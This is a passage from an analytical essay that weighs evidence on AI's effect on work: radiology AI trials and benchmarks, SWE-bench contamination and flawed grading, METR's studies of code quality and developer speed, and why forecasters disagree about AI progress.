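Later software did improve breast screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published full results in *The Lancet* from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

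The Swedish AI was still a narrow system, so its success didn't depend on general-purpose models. The software had become more accurate, and the clinics used it differently, to help decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The trial can't show how much each change contributed. It also didn't test AI without radiologists, so it supports Hinton's claim about accuracy more than his advice about training.

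But the workload figure is a reason not to assume that saved time always leads to more scans. Screening programs invite women at fixed intervals, so faster reading doesn't by itself lead to more mammograms. A clinic that does little except screening might need fewer radiologists.

### Whether newer models have overcome the narrowness

General-purpose models were poor at reading difficult scans as recently as 2025. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, collected 50 hard cases, each with one image and one clear diagnosis. They gave the cases, without patient histories, to four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five leading models. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. When the testers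 set GPT-5 to reason for longer, it took six times as long and gained one percentage point.

These scores were soon out of date. In November 2025 the same group tested a new Google model on the same cases and published *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The model scored 51% through Google's website and 52% to 60% in three further runs. It recognised a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for another bowel disorder.

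By July 2026 the group had a second version with 200 cases, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Readers state their confidence in each diagnosis and may answer "I don't know". They gain points for a confident correct answer, lose as many for a confident wrong one, and get zero for "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

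Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on the plain share of correct diagnoses. The same model had scored about 30 points below radiologists on the first version of the test, so most of the change probably came from the test rather than from eight months of progress in AI. The cases were different, and radiologists who said "I don't know" instead of guessing would have lowered their own share of correct answers.

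The large gap in points comes from overconfidence. For example, two readers might each get 110 of the 200 cases right with full confidence, which earns ten points a case. If the first gives confident wrong answers to the other 90, it ends with 200 points. If the second gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 70, it ends with 900. The second reader is far more useful in a hospital, because a colleague knows which cases to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since this test, so the 758 may be out of date too.

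General-purpose models seem to be worse at identifying what is in a scan than at interpreting it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that in a study of chest images published in August 2026, models' accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images to them. A good description already contains part of the diagnosis, so the rise overstates how well the models interpret scans. Still, it suggests that a model with better vision could improve quickly.

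Medical models trained on hospitals' own scans have gone further. *RADAR*, published in *Science* in September 2026, describes a model that looks for 146 findings across 18 parts of the abdomen. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou trained it on more than 400,000 CT scans and doctors' reports on them. The company had previously built separate models for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, colon and oesophagus. Each new disease took two or three years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), so one team would have needed nearly 300 years to cover 146 diseases, even at two years each.

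The researchers who built RADAR, a medical imaging AI, first struggled because small abnormalities got lost among overlapping organs. After watching radiologists work through a scan one organ at a time, they designed RADAR to match each organ with the relevant part of the report. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* that they compared RADAR with 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. On average, it did better than all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones.

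RADAR also did well in unfamiliar hospitals. Its developers measured how often it rated a random scan with a given condition as more suspicious than a random scan without it. The average was 91.3% in their main test and about 89.5% at eight outside centres. This measure differs from the accuracy figures Mousa cites, and each outside centre covered only some of the conditions, but a drop of about two points suggests that moving to a new hospital reduces performance much less than it used to.

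Two other medical models support the same conclusion. *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (NIH, 2026) describes Merlin, a model for abdominal CT scans that beat specialised programs at the tasks they were built for. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) reports that a brain-scan model trained on nearly a million examinations outperformed both general-purpose and specialised medical models. Hollon says the general-purpose models are weaker because their developers have no access to hospitals' private scans. If so, a developer could fix much of this weakness by buying access.

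Checking for many conditions at once creates a new problem, however. If a model wrongly raises each of 146 findings in only 2% of healthy patients, it will produce about three false alarms per healthy patient (146 × 0.02 = 2.9), which someone has to dismiss. According to a July 2026 review summarised in AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test*, most of the evidence for such models still comes from benchmarks and old scans. None of these models yet has a result as strong as the Swedish trial's.

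### Which obstacles remain

The obstacles that kept the older tools from replacing radiologists therefore apply to newer systems to very different degrees.

| Obstacle in Mousa's account | Can a better model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Each tool finds one thing | Yes, and medical models largely have for some types of scan |
| Accuracy falls in other hospitals | Yes, and RADAR's fell only slightly |
| Doctors trust wrong output | Only partly, because good explanations can make errors more persuasive |
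| Public insurers require a physician's reading | No, this needs a change in the rules |
| Malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses by AI alone | Not directly, though years of safe use might persuade them |
| Radiologists do other work | Only if AI can do that work too |

The answer about trust is based on the August 2026 study of chest images. When language models gave better reasons for their suggestions, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but also accepted more wrong ones.

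Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks regulations are already the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said. But AuntMinnie's article says AI isn't ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. Katz's main example was screening mammography, where the evidence for AI is strongest, though even the Swedish trial kept radiologists involved. His claim is much harder to defend for the difficult cases in Radiology's Last Exam.

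If Katz is even partly right, a change in the law could quickly change radiologists' jobs without any advance in AI. Someone forecasting their employment in 2030 should follow Medicare's payment rules at least as closely as AI benchmark scores.

### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that radiologists' success is no reason to expect that AI won't displace workers in other fields, because so many rules protect radiologists. Its author picked ten AI radiology products at random and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had its own billing code, and providers could use that code only if a person also did some of the work. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would still need a doctor's signature to get paid, and would probably face lawsuits over the AI's mistakes.

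A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that few of these protections exist for software developers. Mousa's example of what can happen without them is content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions about removing content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

Gans draws the opposite lesson. People had called radiologists a canary in the coal mine because their work seemed so easy to automate. A canary may die for reasons other than gas, but if it lives, miners can assume the air is safe. Since radiologists are thriving, Gans thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere.

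Radiologists can serve as an early warning for other office workers only if both groups are similarly exposed to AI. Suppose there is a 95% chance that radiologists would be thriving in 2026 if AI posed little threat to other office jobs, and an 80% chance, because of their legal protection, if the threat were serious. The likelihood ratio is then 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so seeing radiologists thrive would raise a person's estimate that the threat is small from 50% to only 54%. Without the legal protection, the 80% figure might be 30%, and the same observation would raise the estimate from 50% to 76%.

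A better reply is that many other jobs are protected too. A commenter on the essay argued that surprisingly few jobs remain exposed after setting aside manual work, which needs better robots, and work that law or custom reserves for people, though nobody in the discussion counted them. Radiology is probably a fair guide to other licensed professions where mistakes lead to lawsuits, but a poor guide to programming or translation.

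### How to use a study of superseded systems

The same approach works for any result from a system that developers have since replaced. The reader should identify what caused the result, check whether newer systems have removed that cause, and keep the part of the finding whose cause remains. GPT-5's 30% score on Radiology's Last Exam depended on one model's visual ability, so it became a poor guide to the best models within about two months of publication. The rule that a physician must do the final reading does not depend on any model, so evidence about its effects stays useful until the rule changes.

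A Polish study published in 2025 shows that a finding can still apply after the software involved is out of date. It followed doctors who had become used to AI that points out growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they had the AI, and in 22.4% when they later worked without it. The examinations took place in 2021 and 2022, so the software was about three years old when the study came out.

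The drop in the study probably happened because doctors had come to depend on the software, and more accurate software gives them more reason to do so. The finding may therefore apply even more strongly to newer systems, although a critic could reasonably ignore anything the study implied about how many growths AI can detect. The study's main weakness is that the researchers compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed in between.

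Xiao Wenbo, who heads the radiology department at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, has the same worry about young colleagues. With the model's help they can write reports almost as good as a senior doctor's, but without it their reports drop back to a junior doctor's level. Xiao wants them to read each scan themselves before they look at the AI's answer and, when it has found something they missed, to work out why.

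## How far benchmark scores and firsthand experience can be trusted

Recent results can outweigh an old record of failed predictions only if they measure what the forecaster wants to know. Software engineering is the best field for checking this, because researchers have studied the same kind of work with benchmarks, expert reviews, timed experiments and surveys. The results often conflict. In early 2025, for example, the best AI systems could fix between 40% and 52% of the bugs in a leading programming benchmark, yet experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI.

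### How a score can rise faster than usefulness

That benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that users reported in twelve open-source Python projects and human programmers later fixed. An AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It does not see the tests used to grade its change. Some of these tests failed before the human fix, and the others passed both before and after it. A problem counts as solved only if the AI's change passes every test.

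The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their human solutions are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the problem's description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both a problem's description and its fix from the problem's identification number alone.

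In one problem from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", a name that the description never mentions and a programmer could hardly guess. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, but its written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI counted 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved even though they were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

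A high score is much weaker evidence of ability if the model has seen leaked answers. Suppose a model that can repair unfamiliar software has a 90% chance of scoring above 75%, and a model that can't has a 10% chance when the problems are new to it. A score above 75% then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the model without the ability has seen many of the answers, its chance might be 45%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 2.

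Some models can also find the answer during the test. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI describes running the benchmark without internet access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

Even if no test questions have leaked into the training data, developers can raise a model's score on a programming benchmark by training it on thousands of problems in the same format. The model then learns some programming, along with some habits that help only on that kind of test. A rise on one benchmark is therefore more convincing if scores also rise on tests the developer wasn't preparing for.

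Benchmark tasks also tend to be more fully specified than real work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, which makes the AI programming agent Devin, describes a task from another benchmark in which the AI must write a faster version of a program that compares networks. The instructions list which inputs must work, which features the AI can leave out, and the required speedup (5,000 times). Colleagues seldom explain what they want in such detail. They expect a programmer to notice that the same fault occurs in a second place, or that the project already has a function for the job.

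### What maintainers thought of code that passed the tests

Automatic tests can show that a program works, but not whether anyone would want to keep the code. For a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would keep each one. The maintainers came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code they were reviewing. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

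Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all the problems, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

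The adjustment may be slightly off. Some maintainers may have recognised changes their project had merged years before, which would make the human rate too high and the AI's adjusted rate too low. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which real projects often require.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the reported fault. Someone who wants to know whether AI can repair software at all can ignore the complaints about style, but those complaints matter to people who will maintain the code for years.

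The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. A model that fails half its first reviews might pass nearly all of them after a round of comments. The study does show how much work can remain after a model's code passes the tests.

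Benchmark scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but METR considers this weak evidence that the gap between them is growing. When it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives forecasters good reason to expect less from a model with a given score, but little reason to expect usefulness to grow more slowly than scores.

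### How a test can hide ability

Flawed grading can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests, for instance, requires a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. In one case, a programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests check all three, but the description given to the AI mentions only one.

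About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that repaired every fault as described but never happened to satisfy the hidden requirements would score only about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so these flaws may partly explain the stall that surprised several forecasters that year.

METR found fewer wrongly rejected changes than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable work. But OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests were more likely. METR's maintainers also applied a stricter standard, because they judged whether a change was good enough to merge, not just whether it worked.

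Near the top of the scale, SWE-bench Verified scores became misleading. A capable model could lose points for correct work, and a model that remembered the answers could gain points that were impossible to earn without having seen them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the highest mark they can realistically get. Further improvement then barely changes the score. If only 84% of the problems are fair, a model that fails 5% of those scores about 80%, and one that fails 1% scores about 83%. The second model makes a fifth as many mistakes on the fair problems, but someone watching the score would think progress had nearly stopped.

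Weak tools cause another kind of underestimate. To repair software, a model needs a program that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded this program and the limits on how much text a model could read and write, and the same models scored significantly higher when retested. A low score can therefore reflect the tester's setup, so a failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. One success is enough to show that it has the ability, if the tester has ruled out leaks and grading errors.

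### What FrontierCode adds

Cognition built a benchmark to deal with several of these problems. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than twenty maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over forty hours on each task. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. For each task, a maintainer decides which failed criteria would block a merge and which would only count against the work. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

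The grading also allows for more than one correct answer. When an AI picks a different name for a function, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which would have prevented the "get_annotation" error. The AI also has to write its own tests, and graders run them on the original faulty code. They should fail there, because tests that pass can't detect the fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that a run scores zero if the AI found the solution online.

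Even an expert's standard for accepting code is partly a matter of judgment. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a project's warnings, which were scattered across its code, through one new function. For warnings several lines long, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would move. The maintainer had therefore classed this as a fault that should block the change, but a less careful reviewer might have accepted the code.

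In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on the full set. In October, Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark, with larger tasks and more blocking criteria.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
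| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Opus 5.5 lost nine points between the two versions of the test only because the tasks and the grading changed. A model's score therefore depends heavily on the test designers' choices. Comparisons between models are more informative, but they also depend on the version. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one.

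A score of 49.1% also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. Because a change that fails any blocking criterion gets zero and no change gets more than 100%, the share that passed them all must be at least as high as the score. For example, a model that passed them all on 60% of tasks and averaged 80% of the marks on those would score 48%. Like METR's maintainers, Cognition grades finished work without giving the AI comments to act on.

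### The programmers who thought they were faster

Firsthand evidence covers messy work that benchmarks leave out. People who use AI at work know their own projects well enough to tell whether its output is good, but they find it much harder to judge how long the work would have taken without AI.

Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the time 16 experienced open-source developers took to complete 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers chose the tasks, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, they would probably have used AI mainly on tasks that suited it, and differences between the tasks would have affected the comparison. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

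On average, the developers believed AI had saved them around a fifth of their time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. In an article on how it presented the results, METR called this misjudgment a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The lower end of the interval for the slowdown is close to zero, so the true slowdown may have been tiny, but even a tiny slowdown is far from the speedup the developers believed they had. METR also suspected that the slowdown might not apply to other ways of working or to later models. It still reported the slowdown prominently, although many of its researchers thought AI systems were already impressive and improving quickly.

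Some critics objected that the developers had too little practice with AI tools. In a reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one of the study's authors said that very experienced users may have become worse at working without AI, so AI would save them more time partly because they had lost skill. The author added that expert forecasters knew how experienced the developers were and still greatly overestimated how much time AI would save them. But the author accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the study could not test.

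### What the follow-up found

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. In February 2026, METR published these estimates of how AI changed the time a task took:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
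| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, so the developers were faster. METR described the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means that they slowed down, and some summaries have reversed the finding. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes a different misreading, in posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speed-up. Even if tasks did take 18% less time, developers would finish about 22% more of them per hour (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22).

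METR thinks these estimates of how much AI speeds up developers are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The developers and tasks left in the study were therefore not a fair sample, a distortion called a selection effect.

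Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest.

- If the developer submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%.
- If the developer holds back four of the five that AI speeds up, it cuts the total for the other six from 60 hours to 55, a saving of 8%.

AI is equally useful in both cases, but the study would find a third of the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made their recorded times unreliable. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done by hand.

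Refusing to work without AI shows only that a developer expects AI to help, and the developers in the first study expected that too. METR's argument still holds if developers can tell roughly which tasks AI speeds up most, even if they overestimate the speedup. METR also thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the experiment, which limits the bias. It concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much more.

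### More speed than value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said AI had made work three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The speedup from AI can differ from the gain in value because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours changing code. AI doubles the engineer's coding speed, so the engineer makes twice as many code changes in the same four hours.

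| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at one hour each | 4, at one hour each |
| Code changes | 4, at one hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

The work the engineer did in an eight-hour day before AI would now take six hours, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6), while the work done in eight hours now would once have taken twelve, a gain of 50% (12 ÷ 8). The gain in value should lie between these figures if the engineer divides the time sensibly and judges AI's benefits correctly. For example, if value is the square root of documents × code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

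The gaps between these figures grow as AI gets faster. If a code change that once took five hours now takes one, the same engineer can do the work they did before 1.7 times as fast and the work they do now 3 times as fast, while value rises 2.2 times. The survey's answers show a similar pattern, so a person can truthfully report working three times as fast while producing only about twice as much value. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". An example is an academic building a project website that nobody particularly needed and that would have taken weeks by hand.

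METR has several reasons to doubt even the value figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual experience of AI or strong views about it. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier experiments, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the published work of only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

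Respondents' memories may also be unreliable. Looking back, the median respondent estimated that AI was raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, at a time when METR's first experiment was finding that AI slowed developers down. The groups were different, and value isn't the same as speed, so both could be right. But the respondents' figure is close to the speed-up that developers in the experiment wrongly believed AI had given them. The survey's estimates of 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027 may contain the same kind of error.

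### Newer measurements

In 2026 Epoch AI examined the public record of work on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It used three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI, then added up the estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the daily total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of working days, up from 2% a year before.

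The comparison with 2025 is unreliable because the 2025 figure covers only 101 working days, about two of which passed the mark. The 2026 figure is much better supported, but the three models' estimates for a typical change differed by a factor of 2.5, and nobody would have written all this code by hand. Epoch AI therefore treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gets around some people's refusal to work without AI by giving everyone an AI. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. But because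 the study only compares two models, it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It was also a small trial of the method, on a single task whose results are unusually easy to measure.

The most direct evidence about AI research comes from inside the AI companies, and outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Public tests have problems too, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

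### What each kind of evidence can establish

Forecasters may want to know whether an AI can do something at all, how reliably it does so, or how much people gain on average from using it. One well-checked success, on a benchmark or in a user's own work, is enough to show that an AI can do something, as long as the AI hadn't seen the answer and a person hadn't done the hard part.

Measuring an AI's reliability takes many attempts at a fair sample of tasks. If an AI fails a quarter of the time, about 56 of every thousand people who each try it ten times will never see it fail (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6%), and they may tell others that it always works. People also choose which tasks to give an AI and tend to remember the surprising results, so their experience is a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

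Finding the average benefit requires comparing similar work done with and without AI. The table builds on METR's comparison of benchmarks, trials, records of use and surveys.

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Showing that an ability exists and comparing models | Real tasks may be less tidy or harder to grade |
| Expert review | Finding how much of the output is good enough to use | Reviewers disagree, and the AI often gets only one attempt |
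| Randomized trial | Measuring the average effect of AI | It is slow and expensive, and people may refuse to work without AI |
| Records of real use | Seeing what large numbers of people do with AI | Users choose the tasks, and nobody sees the same work done without AI |
| Survey | Asking about value, which is hard to observe | People estimate the effect badly |
| One person's experience | Discovering new abilities and unexpected failures | It covers few cases, which the person chose |

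Records of real use can mislead forecasters who mistake time saved on selected requests for time saved on whole jobs. A 2025 estimate, which METR discusses, put the productivity gain from the Claude chatbot at about 17% across the economy. It assumed that people regularly used Claude for tasks that made up about 11% of work, measured by wages, and that each took 80% less time. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because people bring Claude the requests it handles best. A translator may save 80% of the time on one paragraph without saving nearly as much on the rest of the job.

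### Combining the evidence on one example

Suppose a company's programmers fix 100 bugs a month, and each takes two hours. A forecaster has to estimate how many of those 200 hours AI will save.

Say that the company's AI scores 80% on a benchmark of similar faults. This is good evidence that it can fix many of them, but the programmers won't simply save 80% of their time. If, as in METR's merge study, only half of the changes that pass the tests are ready to use, then 40 of the 100 are ready, 40 need more work and 20 fail. Suppose that the programmers take a quarter of an hour to check each change, an hour to improve each unfinished one, and the usual two hours to redo each failure:

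100 × ¼ + 40 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 105 hours

That is a saving of about 48%. This estimate could be too low, because the merge study used older models, or too high, because SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small changes. The human fixes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines.

The programmers have been using the AI for a few weeks and say it makes them three times as fast, which would save 67% of their time. Developers in METR's first experiment overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting those 40 points leaves about 27%, although these programmers may be better or worse judges than those developers.

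METR's second experiment measured time savings of 18% and 4%. These are the only figures here from a direct comparison of work with and without AI, but they are probably too low and are based on tools that are now a year old. The forecaster might reasonably estimate a saving of about a third, with a plausible range of 10% to 60%. This estimate covers work the company already did, so the gain in value should be at least as large if the programmers use the spare hours well.

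The company could improve on this by running its own experiment, choosing at random which faults the programmers may use AI on, but a precise result would take months. METR's first experiment had 246 tasks and gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so if the company's times vary as much, one month's 100 faults would give an interval about 58 points wide. Narrowing it to 20 points would take about 840 faults, or more than eight months, and by then the programmers would probably be using a newer model.

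## Why informed observers read the same record differently

Two forecasters could work through that last example with the same figures and still disagree, one expecting the programmers to save 15% of their time and the other 50%. One may have watched the AI work on the company's own code. They may trust METR's merge study to different degrees. They may have started with different expectations of new software. Or one may be estimating hours saved while the other is estimating the value of the extra work. Larger disagreements about AI have the same four sources, and more evidence helps with only some of them.

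### People who have seen different evidence

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla and a member of OpenAI's founding team, described a growing gap in how people understood AI's abilities. Many people had formed their opinion by trying the free version of ChatGPT the year before. They laughed at videos of OpenAI's voice mode getting simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Others paid for the newest programming agents and used them professionally. They had watched an agent spend an hour reorganising an entire program, or finish work they would have expected to take days or weeks.

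Paying for better models explained only part of the difference. Karpathy thought someone who spent $200 a month on the best models, but used them for search, writing or advice, would also have missed the most dramatic improvements, which were in programming and other technical work. Developers can train a model to program by automatically rewarding code that passes its tests, whereas good writing is much harder to grade. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

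Both groups could be right about what they had seen, but each had seen an unrepresentative sample. Someone who has only watched agents write code can overestimate AI in general as easily as someone who has only used the free voice mode can underestimate it. Karpathy was describing social media posts rather than survey results, and plenty of heavy users are unimpressed. One reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that the case for superintelligence by 2030 was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel also uses AI daily and agrees that current models fall well short of automating office work, so more time with those models is unlikely to settle their disagreement about 2030.

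Outsiders can't obtain some of the evidence. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

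The main published measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

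The evidence for a speed-up comes partly from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump with Mythos. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) That argument no longer works once unreleased models are included.

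Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Readers can't judge most of the evidence themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report in November. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the material could speed up other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

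Even readers of the full report might disagree. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### People who read the same evidence differently

METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same private data when they assessed the models Anthropic had in July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but says the models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

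People who expect similar gains on benchmarks can still disagree about how much those gains reveal about progress towards AGI, and this disagreement can put their forecasts decades apart. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. At the time of the comparison, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil had argued publicly that AGI was several decades away. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel around the time Mechanize launched, Erdil estimated that it would take another three decades.

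Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match human experts on every benchmark of AI research in 2027. One thinks it will take four more years to overcome everything the benchmarks leave out, and the other thinks it will take thirty. If AI reaches those scores in 2027, both forecasters will have been right about the benchmarks, but neither will have learned much about how long the rest will take.

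Benchmarks leave out much of what real work involves. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. It quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the forecasts for 2025 largely supported this, except that AI companies' revenue grew faster than either group expected.

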